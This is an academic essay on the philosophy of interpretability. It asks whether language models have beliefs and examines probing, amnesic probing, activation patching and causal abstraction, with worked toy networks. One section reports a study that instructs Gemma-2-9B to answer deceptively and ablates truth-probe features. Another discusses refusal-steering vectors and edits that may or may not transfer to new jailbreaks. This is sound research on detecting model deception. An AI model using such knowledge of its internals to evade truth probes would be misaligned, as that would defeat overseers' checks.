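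Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, recommends caution about all such language. People say "My phone thinks we're in the car park", which is harmless because everyone understands it as shorthand. Shanahan leaves open the possibility that a system based on a language model could deserve to be described as having beliefs. Interpretationists go further than he does, because they hold that an attribution that predicts behaviour well enough is true, not just convenient.

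Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids taking sides by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, would then quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, even though the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. Dennett's restriction can help answer this objection. ELIZA turned users' sentences into questions by matching keywords. Anyone who has read its short script can predict its replies better than someone who attributes curiosity to it, but no comparably short script predicts a modern chatbot's replies.

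### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" describes a machine that converses sensibly because its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that starts like the current one and prints the next line. Block argued that such a machine has no intelligence of its own, however well it talks. If he is right, sensible behaviour isn't enough for intelligence, and the process that produces the behaviour matters too.

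The machine couldn't exist, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of only 20 tokens, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Smith and colleagues make the same point about storing all of GPT-3's possible outputs. Sensible answers to a wide range of new prompts are therefore strong evidence that a network isn't a lookup table. But a realist can accept this, because it only makes behaviour good evidence for a suitable process. The argument from size also fails in small cases, since a four-row table gives the same answers as both of the two-bit networks in the first section.

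Some philosophers accept the result. Schwitzgebel says that on behaviourist and interpretationist theories, even a figure of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted as a believer would. He thinks such a figure is conceivable but not physically possible. His own theory also requires the right experiences, so a lookup table without them would be at best an in-between case. An interpretationist could instead add a condition that excludes lookup tables. Dennett's comparison with other ways of predicting a system doesn't exclude them, because predicting a table's behaviour by attributing beliefs is far shorter than reading the table. The condition would have to mention the internal process, which would concede Block's point.

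Attributing beliefs to the table does no harm when the goal is to predict what a model will say next, but it is very misleading when the goal is to predict the effect of changing one part of the system, because changing one entry in the table affects only one reply.

### Putnam's super-spartans

Hilary Putnam argued against this view in "Brains and Behavior" (1963). He imagined "super-spartans", people who feel pain but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. He then imagined a community whose members don't even admit to being in pain. If these people still feel pain, pain can't be a disposition to behave in certain ways.

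Schwitzgebel's wide theory can accommodate this because the feelings are still there. He also distinguishes excused from unexcused absence of behaviour. A paralysed person can believe something without acting on it, but if someone felt sure of P and, for no reason, was not inclined to say so or act on it, we would no longer know whether to say they believed P. Narrow theories can appeal to desires. A spy who knows where the documents are and denies it is acting in a way that would satisfy her desires if her beliefs were true, and she would act differently if she changed sides.

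The extreme version of the case is less troubling for networks than for people. Suppose some information inside a network makes no difference to its output on any prompt, like bit *a* in the two-bit networks. Behavioural theories imply that the network has no state concerning that information, but so does Harding's use criterion, so this isn't a special defect of behavioural theories. The more realistic case is a state that shows up in the output only under some prompts. Whether it counts as a state on a behavioural theory then depends on which prompts the theory includes.

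### One model, many characters

A language model can switch between playing a detective, a liar and a helpful assistant, and small changes in wording can change what it asserts. Smith and colleagues point out that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This makes it hard to test for a belief by changing the circumstances, since the change may alter the belief or prompt the model to play a role. Observers can usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions by assuming familiar goals, such as finding food, but they are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are its assertions, so no other behaviour shows which of two contradictory assertions is sincere.

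Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One explanation they suggest is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. But if the interpreter can choose any goal and suppose any amount of lying, almost every transcript fits some set of beliefs, so this explanation needs independent evidence for the goal.

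They also suggest that each session produces a separate agent. Chalmers similarly argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. An online essay, *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors*, adds that such an entity isn't fictional the way Frodo is, because it responds to what we say. This is a good reason to attribute behaviour to the conversation, but it doesn't establish what to attribute behaviour to when one conversation contains several characters.

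Dividing the model up in this way also seems to remove most of the evidence. A disposition concerns what the same agent would do in other circumstances, and if every new prompt creates a new agent, there are no other circumstances to test. A researcher can get around this by branching the conversation, running the model many times from the same opening text and continuing differently each time, which nobody can do with a person. If a character keeps asserting P under friendly questions, hostile questions and tasks where P matters, the assertion is part of a stable pattern, at least for that opening.

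In the logic experiment, one version of the prompt includes four worked examples and the other has none. If each conversation is a separate agent, the agent that saw the examples scored 81.9%, and the agent that saw none and always answers YES has not shown that it knows anything. If the agent is the model across all its prompts, the examples bring out an ability it already had. Both descriptions fit the same answers, so a behavioural claim about what "the model" knows is incomplete without the range of prompts it covers.

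## Defining a state by all the responses a system would give

A behavioural claim about a model needs to state the range of prompts it covers. Theorists of computing machines worked out how to state such a range decades before language models existed. They fix the set of tests an experimenter may run, and treat two conditions of a machine as equivalent if no test in the set can tell them apart. The tests can also include readings of hidden units, in which case the definition gives an internal state instead of a behavioural one.

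### Moore's machine

In "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), Edward Moore imagined an experimenter with a sealed machine. The machine is in one of finitely many states, and its output depends only on its current state. The experimenter feeds in a string of symbols, each of which can move the machine to a new state, and writes down the outputs. Two states are indistinguishable if every input string produces the same outputs from both. Merging all indistinguishable states gives a smaller machine that behaves exactly like the original.

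If every pair of states is distinguishable, one might expect some experiment to reveal which state the machine started in. Moore proved that this doesn't follow, using a machine with four states:

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

State 4 is the only one with an output of 1. Among the others, input 0 separates state 2 from states 1 and 3, and input 1 separates state 3 from states 1 and 2, so the experimenter can tell any two states apart. But if the machine starts in state 1, input 0 moves it to state 4, just as it would from state 3, and no later output can show whether it started in state 1 or state 3. Input 1 moves it to state 3, just as it would from state 2, and no later output can show whether it started in state 1 or state 2. Whichever input the experimenter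 tries first, they lose the chance to make the distinction that the other input would have allowed. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text on limits to measurement in physics and computing, describes this result as a discrete analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

This limit exists only because the experimenter has a single machine and can't restart it. With two copies in the same state, the experimenter could give 0 to one and 1 to the other, and the outputs would identify the state. Researchers can do this with a neural network by saving the activations at one layer and running the later layers from them as often as they like, with a different continuation each time. Testing one continuation doesn't prevent them from testing another, though there are usually far too many to test them all.

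### Predictions as a state

Moore's experimenter knows the table of states and only has to find out which one the machine was in. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, define a state without such a table, for systems that may also behave randomly. In their terms, a test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "do u₁, see o₁, do u₂, see o₂". Given a history h of what has happened so far, the prediction for a test t is the probability of seeing its observations if somebody takes its actions:

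P(t|h) = P(ht) / P(h)

Here ht is the history followed by the test. A set of tests forms a predictive state representation if their predictions are enough to calculate the prediction for every other test. The state is then the list of predictions for the tests in that set.

One example is a system with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one step left or right at random, except that a step outward from either end leaves it where it is. The action "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that a reset gives 1 if the system is already at the right-hand end. Just after a reset, the probability that another reset gives 1 is 1. It is 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, then keeps falling towards 0.2. This single prediction isn't a complete state, because it is the same after one float as after two. Adding the prediction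 for "float, then reset" distinguishes these cases, since the pair is (0.5, 0.5) after one float and (0.5, 0.375) after two. The two predictions together are enough to predict everything else.

The usual alternative is a model that assumes a set of hidden states and keeps a belief state, a probability for each of them. Littman and colleagues proved that predictive states can be just as compact. If every other prediction has to be a weighted sum of the predictions for the chosen tests, a predictive state never needs more tests than there are states in the smallest hidden-state model.

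They also say that knowing the outcome of every possible test would mean knowing everything there is to know about the system. But the list of predictions doesn't give the system's position. After three floats, the system is in one particular position, and the predictive state is (0.375, 0.375) whichever position that is. In the physicists' terms, the predictive state is epistemic, since it depends on what the observer has seen. Moore also defines states by responses, but his states are conditions of the machine, so defining a state by responses doesn't by itself make it ontic or epistemic.

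### Response profiles

In *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ask when learning to predict a system amounts to learning its state. They are interested in prediction generally, and in brain recordings in particular. They do not study probes of language models, so any conclusion about probes extrapolates from their work.

They start by fixing a query universe 𝒰, which is a set of questions that each have a number as the answer. A state is a function f that gives an answer f(q) to every query q in 𝒰, and two configurations that agree on every query count as the same state. Zhang and colleagues call this complete response profile the system's "ontic state". The distance between two states is the largest difference between their answers:

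d_𝒰(f, g) = sup |f(q) − g(q)| over all q in 𝒰

An experimenter can ask only some of the queries. The query ambiguity of a set P measures how much those queries leave open. It is the greatest distance between two possible states whose answers on P differ by at most r:

ω_P(r) = sup d_𝒰(f, g) over all f, g with d_P(f, g) ≤ r

Learning involves two separate sets of queries. An encoder receives the answers to the input queries Q and turns them into a learned state. From the learned state, a predictor estimates the answers to the target queries P, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the whole profile. The prediction error L is the worst error over all possible states when the predictor is as good as this encoder allows. The recovery error R is the corresponding figure for the decoder. Zhang and colleagues prove that

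L ≤ R ≤ ω_P(2L)

The proof considers pairs of states that the encoder merges by giving them the same learned state. The predictor has to return the same answers for both, so its best choice is halfway between their correct answers. L is therefore half the largest difference between merged states on the targets P, so merged states differ by at most 2L on P and by at most ω_P(2L) overall. A decoder that returns any one of the merged states is wrong by at most that amount. The lower bound holds because reconstructing the whole profile includes predicting the targets.

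Accurate prediction therefore guarantees accurate recovery only if states that look alike on the targets are alike on everything else.

### The bound on a two-bit network

Network 1, from the two-bit examples, copies its input bits a and b into two hidden units and outputs b. Suppose the universe contains three queries, one for each hidden unit and one for the output. The input (a, b) then puts the network in the state (a, b, b), so the four possible states are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The two hidden-unit queries are the input queries, and the output query is the only target.

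An encoder that keeps only b predicts the output with zero error. But because it discards a, it merges (0, 0, 0) with (1, 0, 0), and (0, 1, 1) with (1, 1, 1). Zhang and colleagues require the decoder to return a state that the system can be in, so it must return 0 or 1 for the first unit, and its worst error is 1. (If it could return ½, the worst error would be ½.) The upper bound is also 1, since (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) have the same output and differ by 1 on the first unit.

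An encoder that keeps both bits also has zero prediction error, but its recovery error is zero too. The upper bound remains 1, because it depends only on the targets and the prediction error. Prediction error alone is not enough to tell which of the two encoders has kept the whole state.

Telling them apart requires a target that depends on a. If someone swapped the values of the network's hidden units, the network would output a, so that output is one possible target. Adding the swap query to the universe and to the targets gives the last two columns of the table.

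| Encoder keeps | Recovery error | Prediction error (output) | Upper bound | Prediction error (output and swapped output) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| a | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With both targets, an encoder that predicts perfectly must have kept the whole state.

A state can be recovered perfectly and still be hard to read. The decoder can be any function, so the recovery error is zero whenever the encoder gives different states different codes, however scrambled the codes are. An encoder that stored a and a XOR b, as the hidden layer of network 2 does, would have a recovery error of zero even though no linear probe can read b from it. Mutual information has the same weakness because it also doesn't depend on how scrambled the codes are.

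### How many targets are enough

For state spaces of low dimension, Zhang and colleagues show that some set of at most m target queries gives every encoder the guarantee

R ≤ (2/α) L + ((2 + α)/α) (C²/2m)^(1/(2d))

The number d describes how quickly the state space needs more representative points as the resolution gets finer, and C is a constant in that count. α, which is at most 1, is the smallest share of the difference between two states that must show up somewhere outside the input queries. The last term shrinks slowly as m grows. Halving it takes 2^(2d) times as many targets, which is 64 times as many if d is 3 and about a million times if d is 10.

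They also construct a family of states for which this rate can't be improved by more than a constant factor if the same set of targets has to work for every encoder. For that family, someone who already knows the encoder can choose a single target that keeps the recovery error to at most twice the prediction error. But choosing that target requires knowing all the possible states, and researchers usually don't.

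### Synthetic systems and rat brains

Zhang and colleagues first tested their results on artificial systems in which they knew every response. A state was a point x on a sphere, on a torus (a product of circles), or in a box with 16,384 independent coordinates. Each query returned tanh(±a·xᵢ + c) for one coordinate xᵢ, with a and c fixed for that query. They trained an encoder and a predictor together, then used the known formula to find the possible state that best fit the predicted answers.

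In these systems, the targets distinguish all the states exactly when they cover every coordinate. If a researcher draws targets at random, 211 are enough for a 95% chance of covering a 32-dimensional sphere, and 452 are enough for a torus made of 32 circles. For the same chance, the box needs 32,711 of the 32,768 available targets.

The calculated upper bound on the recovery error over all possible states averaged 0.06 for the largest torus, 0.23 for the box and 0.90 for the largest sphere. The largest possible distance between two states was 1.81, so the guarantee for the sphere is weak. The median actual error on test states was 7.5% of the corresponding estimate. In these systems, ordinary training reduced the prediction error enough for the guarantee to rule out some possible recovery errors. But the systems satisfy the theorem's assumptions by construction, so they can't show how often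 real systems do.

The second set of experiments used HC-3, a public collection of recordings from the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex of rats. Zhang and colleagues selected 25 sessions from four animals. Each query asked how many times a given neuron had fired in the past second. They used 40% of the neurons as inputs and up to another 40% as targets. They trained on the first 45% of each session and tested on the last 25%. With all the targets, the error was 21.0% lower than from always predicting the median of the training data. With half of them, it was 7.0% lower.

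Nobody knows a rat's complete response profile, so Zhang and colleagues tested recovery on a larger network trained on the same task. They treated its hidden vector of 6,528 numbers as the state to recover. They then trained a smaller network separately and estimated the larger network's hidden vector by averaging its vectors from training moments that the smaller network encoded similarly. Compared with estimates from the same small network before training, training raised R², the share of variance explained, by an average of 0.024, with a standard deviation of 0.012 over three repetitions.

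| Animal | Sessions | Mean gain in R² | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ec012 | 1 | 0.062 | 0.070 |
| ec013 | 7 | 0.048 | 0.017 |
| ec014 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| ec016 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.028 |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the mean gain is positive for every animal, but for three of the four it is smaller than the standard deviation, and for the animal with the most sessions it is close to zero. Even a large gain would have shown only that two networks trained on the same recordings for the same task had become more alike. Both could still lack the same information about the rat. Zhang and colleagues call the hidden vector a "surrogate" for the ontic state, but it isn't a response profile as they define it, so the experiment doesn't test whether prediction recovers one.

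### Choosing the queries

In these experiments the neural network is the learner, and the system is a rat or an artificial set of states. For a claim about a model's internal state, the network is the system, and the choice of queries determines which states it has. In the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, the model always answers YES to the problem as given, so if that one-word answer is the only query, all 1,200 problems put the model in the same state. Adding the answer it would give after four worked examples splits the problems into two groups. Adding every number in the layer-18 activation gives each problem its own state, if different prompts produce different activations. An operationalist could also use the score of a particular classifier as a query.

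Each of the three readings of a state claim corresponds to a choice of queries, so two researchers who write down their queries will at least know whether they disagree. But the definition doesn't specify which queries to admit. Realists will want to include unit readings, which behaviourists will want to leave out. Zhang and colleagues fix the universe of queries before they define any states, so their theorems hold for either choice and can't be used to choose between them.

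A response profile also leaves out much of what realists mean by a representation. Harding's criteria require both that the system use the representation and that the representation could be wrong. If unit readings count as responses, bit a is part of network 1's state even though the network never uses it. A profile also cannot be wrong, because a state such as (0, 1, 1) is only a list of three answers and doesn't specify that the second unit stands for b.

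Query ambiguity may be more useful to probing researchers than the definition of a state. Hu and colleagues argued that a model's exact next-token probabilities identify the prompt under certain conditions. The output then also determines the activations, so ω_P(0) is zero even if the universe contains every activation. But two logic problems might produce very different activations and probabilities that differ by less than a millionth, which would make the ambiguity at a tolerance of one millionth large. Mutual information does not capture this difference, while ω_P(r) shows how much of the internal state an observer could recover from the output with realistic precision.

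### The word "ontic"

Zhang and colleagues have some justification for calling a response profile ontic, because it includes answers to questions that nobody ever asked and so doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The older definition is stricter, since it allows two conditions to differ even if every possible observation comes out the same.

The two definitions give different states for the Bell–Mermin model from quantum theory. In the older sense, the model's ontic state is a pair of arrows. If the queries are all the possible measurements, Zhang and colleagues' definition counts all pairs that give the same results as one state, which can be represented by a single arrow, as in the Kochen–Specker model.

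The result is stranger for a network, because researchers can read the difference that the definition leaves out. If the output is the only query, network 1 is in the same "ontic state" when its hidden units hold (0, 1) as when they hold (1, 1). Moore would have avoided this problem by describing these as two states that are indistinguishable, meaning they can differ in ways that the permitted experiments can't detect.

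## Whether intervening on activations shows that a state is real

Editing a network's activations can reveal things that reading them can't. In network 1, a probe reads bit a as easily as bit b, but only flipping the unit that holds b changes the output. Many researchers conclude that if editing the information about a property changes the output in the expected way, the network represents that property and doesn't merely contain information about it. Harding's use criterion and the usual interpretation of the Othello-GPT edits both rely on this inference. How strongly an edit supports it depends on what else the edit changed and what the researcher compared it with.

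### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses grammatical properties by removing them from its activations. Erasing one probe's direction usually isn't enough, because a new probe can often detect the property along another direction. They therefore used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the directions the classifier relied on, and repeats the process on what is left until a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's word-prediction layer then predicts the word from what remains of the activation.

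In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any edit was about 94%. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
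| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries easily, but removing them from the activations did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to show that probe accuracy and importance are unrelated in general, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a property can be easy to decode without affecting the task.

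Phrase boundaries make no difference when BERT can see the word it is predicting. But when Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as happens in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. So BERT probably does use phrase boundaries when the word is hidden.

The dependency result is also weaker than it looks, because the algorithm removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. The control shows that removing almost any 738 directions would have caused most of the damage.

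### Complete and selective edits

Elazar and colleagues added a second control to check whether an edit removed more than the intended property. They gave the correct labels back to the model as an extra input and retrained the next layer. If performance recovers, they infer that losing the property is enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% with the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% with dependency labels, so the dependency edit had removed other information too.

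Network 2 passes this control but shouldn't, since its answers don't depend on a. Its hidden units hold a and a XOR b, and it outputs b. Setting the first unit to 0 removes a, and the output step then returns a XOR b, which matches b on only half the inputs. Restoring a repairs the damage completely, because a and a XOR b together determine b. The network therefore seems to use a, but the edit lowered its accuracy by destroying the information about b.

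Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, require an edit to be complete, meaning that it fully removes or changes the target property, and selective, meaning that it leaves other properties as they were. Setting the first unit of network 2 to 0 is complete for a but not selective. Canby and colleagues combine completeness c and selectivity s into a reliability score, the harmonic mean 2cs/(c + s). An edit with c = 0.9 and s = 0.3 scores 0.45, whereas the ordinary average is 0.6. The harmonic mean is sensible here because a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, cites this work for the finding that there is a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity in interventions.

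An edit that also changes other properties can make a property the model doesn't use look important. If the edit leaves some of the target information in place, a property the model does use can look unused. Nullspace projection is only guaranteed to remove information that a linear classifier could recover. Elazar and colleagues also assume that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the property. That is reasonable when the next step is linear, but it fails in network 2, where logistic regression can't recover b even though the network outputs b.

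Researchers also have to measure how much of a property remains after they edit the activations, and they usually do this with another probe. A claim that the model uses the property therefore depends on whether that probe can be trusted.

### Features near a truth probe

A direction can influence behaviour even though the features that most resemble it have little effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements whose direction, they say, was already known to affect behaviour. They broke the direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of fixed directions dᵢ, called features, each multiplied by its strength fᵢ on that input. Only a few features are active at once. The probe's reading is then approximately

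w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by |w·dᵢ|, their alignment with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in fᵢ affects the model's preference for answering "True" over "False". The top 200 features in each ranking had 22 in common, a small overlap but more than the two or so expected by chance.

They then told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and removed features from its activation at layer 20. The first column of results comes from the full data, with 16 features in each set. The second is the average of five runs on resampled data, and the third comes from ranking the features on half of the statements and testing them on the other half.

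| Features removed | Answers flipped, full data | Five resamples | Held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13.0% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High on the probe's list only | 6.1% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Removing 54 features from the first group flipped 26.9% of answers. Features that ranked high only on the probe's list shifted the probe's own reading by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for features on both lists.

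Part of this pattern follows from the design, since Tiwari and colleagues chose the first group partly for its influence on the output. On the held-out half, the gap between the first two groups is also modest, and both are far above random. Much of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that the ranking by |w·dᵢ| ignores fᵢ, so a feature can rank high even if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's reading, including fᵢ, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. So the features that contribute most to this probe's reading do affect behaviour, but the probe's weights alone are a poor way to find them.

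Removing the shared features also flipped answers mostly in one direction. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not improve. A feature that encodes truth could produce this result, but so could one that merely favours the word "True".

Similarly, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports that small transformers trained on balanced brackets carry decodable signals for depth, distance and the most recently opened bracket, but that these signals play different causal roles.

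### Choosing what to compare an edit with

Random directions may be too easy to beat. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in which an expert endorses a wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. Eftekharizadeh then asked whether the identity of the endorsed option still influences the model while it explains its answer, and measured each edit against a matched one:

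specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

Δ(I_C) is the effect of the edit that targets the property, and Δ(I₀) is the effect of an edit made by the same procedure but without information about the property. In the strongest case, a fitted direction predicted the endorsed option with an R² of 0.95, and editing along it had a larger effect than editing along a random direction of matching geometry in all three runs. But when Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction to scrambled labels in the same way, editing along that direction produced 61 to 76% of the effect of the original edit. Presumably the fitting procedure tends to find directions the network is sensitive to, whatever the labels are.

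Amnesic probing has the same problem because it uses random directions as its control. A scrambled-label control would better test whether, for instance, named entities matter to BERT. If a result fails that control, this doesn't show that the network ignores the property, which might still have an effect through another layer or a non-linear code. Eftekharizadeh allows only the verdict "not established" in such cases.

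Some edits have given stronger evidence that a state is real. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), researchers gave language models sequences from processes with hidden states and edited the models' belief states. Injecting a particular belief moved the predictions towards those that belief implies, and an arbitrary edit did not. General disruption is a much less plausible explanation when the effect depends on which belief was injected.

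Testing a second task can also help show whether an intervention's effect is selective. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) erased the direction between the average text representation and the average image representation in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images. This lowered accuracy on navigation problems written in words by 27.6 points but raised accuracy on Boolean expressions by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions matched this result. In two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, probes could decode spatial information from the pathway for understanding images, but removing directions or subspaces from that pathway did not selectively damage spatial reasoning in any of the researchers' tests.

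A successful edit may still be weak evidence that a state is real, as an experiment with logic problems shows. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" almost every time, although a linear probe could decode the correct answer with an AUC of up to 1.00. Villuri and colleagues found nearly the same pattern. The paper also examined pairs of equivalent problems that got different answers, copying activations from the run on the original wording into the run on the new wording. Copying the late layers often restored the original answer. But the activation at that stage contains nearly everything that determines the answer, so copying all of it replaces the verdict along with whatever else differs between the runs. The edit is therefore complete but hardly selective, and the paper notes that errors may have arisen earlier.

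### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a problem that arises even when an edit changes just one direction and the output changes exactly as intended. Suppose a network takes a number x, sets its three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit carries x but has no effect on the output, the second can affect the output but is always zero, and only the third carries x to the output.

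Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit entirely, and copy the component along v from a run on x′ into a run on x:

h(x) + (v·h(x′) − v·h(x)) v = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

The output becomes (x′ − x) + x = x′, exactly as if the input had changed. This happens because the intervention transfers the difference in the idle first unit to the second, which activates a pathway that is dormant whenever the network runs normally. By the usual standard, v would still count as where the network represents x.

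Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in a reply that Makelov and colleagues' technical definition of an illusion also covers explanations that everyone would consider good. They also argued that the illusions found in real models were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their edits, but credited the examples with advancing the field.

The example stands whatever one thinks of the definition, but the problem it shows is more likely with some interventions than others. A search for directions that change the output could easily find v. Training a probe on ordinary activations would not lead it to put weight on the second unit, because that unit never varies. The problem is therefore less likely in the Othello-GPT edits, whose directions came from probes trained to read the board and not from a search for changes in the predicted moves. It is still possible, since editing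 a board square by square may produce activations that no real game would. A researcher can check for this by comparing edited activations with normal ones, which in the example would reveal an abnormal value in the second unit.

### Too many matching algorithms

Researchers often want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, not only that one variable matters. The standard test uses an alignment map, an invertible function that translates a hidden activation into the algorithm's variables. The researcher changes one variable to the value it has on another input, translates the result back into an activation, and runs the rest of the network. The network passes if its output always matches the algorithm's output after the same change.

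Consider an odd algorithm for the two-bit task: keep a, compute V = a XOR b, and output a XOR V. Network 1 simply copies both bits and outputs b, so it doesn't appear to do this. But the map

φ(h₁, h₂) = (h₁, h₁ XOR h₂)

translates its hidden units into a and V. If we change V to V′ and translate back, the hidden units become a and a XOR V′, and the network outputs a XOR V′, just as the algorithm would. Network 1 passes every test of this kind, although none of its parts ever computes an XOR. The map did that. The same map makes network 2 pass as a network that just copies its inputs, so with this map available, such tests can't tell the two networks apart.

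Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a far more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the alignment map can be any non-linear function. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". The random models matched the algorithm perfectly on the test, though they couldn't do the task.

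This is the triviality objection to probing, applied to interventions. Researchers answer it the same way, by limiting the allowed functions, usually to linear ones. They must then defend that limit.

A limit doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several subnetworks could reproduce the same behaviour, that one subnetwork could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the intervention tests on the same network.

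### Estimands and rungs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. How well a probe can decode validity from layer 18 is a different estimand from how much the model's answers change when someone erases the probe's direction.

An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that you can't tell apart using the available interactions with a model. An estimand is identifiable up to such a class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class and different values for different classes. You can then measure it to learn which class contains the true hypothesis, but not which hypothesis in that class is true. If you can only send prompts and read answers, "this is network 1" and "this is network 2" belong to the same class. If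 you can also flip the first hidden unit, you can tell them apart, because the flip changes only network 2's answer.

They sort questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder, and illustrate it with a model that refuses harmful requests. Here h is the activation and y is 1 if the model refuses.

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it doesn't support |
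|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does h predict refusal, so that p(y given h) ≠ p(y)? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does setting h to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | Edits here change refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the edit works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful request that the model obeyed, which change to h would have made it refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused refusal | The same holds for other requests |

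Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. For example, a steering vector that reliably produces refusals gives researchers a "control handle", but it doesn't show that the model has a refusal variable. The vector may combine several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

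Their view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. Nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at once, but anyone with the weights can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else the same. Counterfactuals about the named state are harder to verify, such as whether the model would have refused if it had judged the request harmful. Many different activations might count as that judgement, and choosing one already requires a view about what the judgement is in the network, just as changing a in network 2 required a decision about whether b should stay fixed.

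Joshi and colleagues also hold that what anyone can identify depends on the interactions available. Two iron filings, one of them magnetized, look and weigh the same, and we can tell them apart only with a magnet. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can recover them separately. They say identifiability is about what can be recovered, "not about what entities exist".

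### How far interventions support realism

That last remark sounds operational, with the set of available interactions replacing the probe family. An operationalist could extend the definition so that "the model represents Z" means that a stated kind of probe can recover Z and that a stated kind of edit to Z changes the output by more than a stated control does. This claim is testable and more useful than one about decoding alone, but it depends on the researcher's choice of probe, edit and control, instead of the probe alone.

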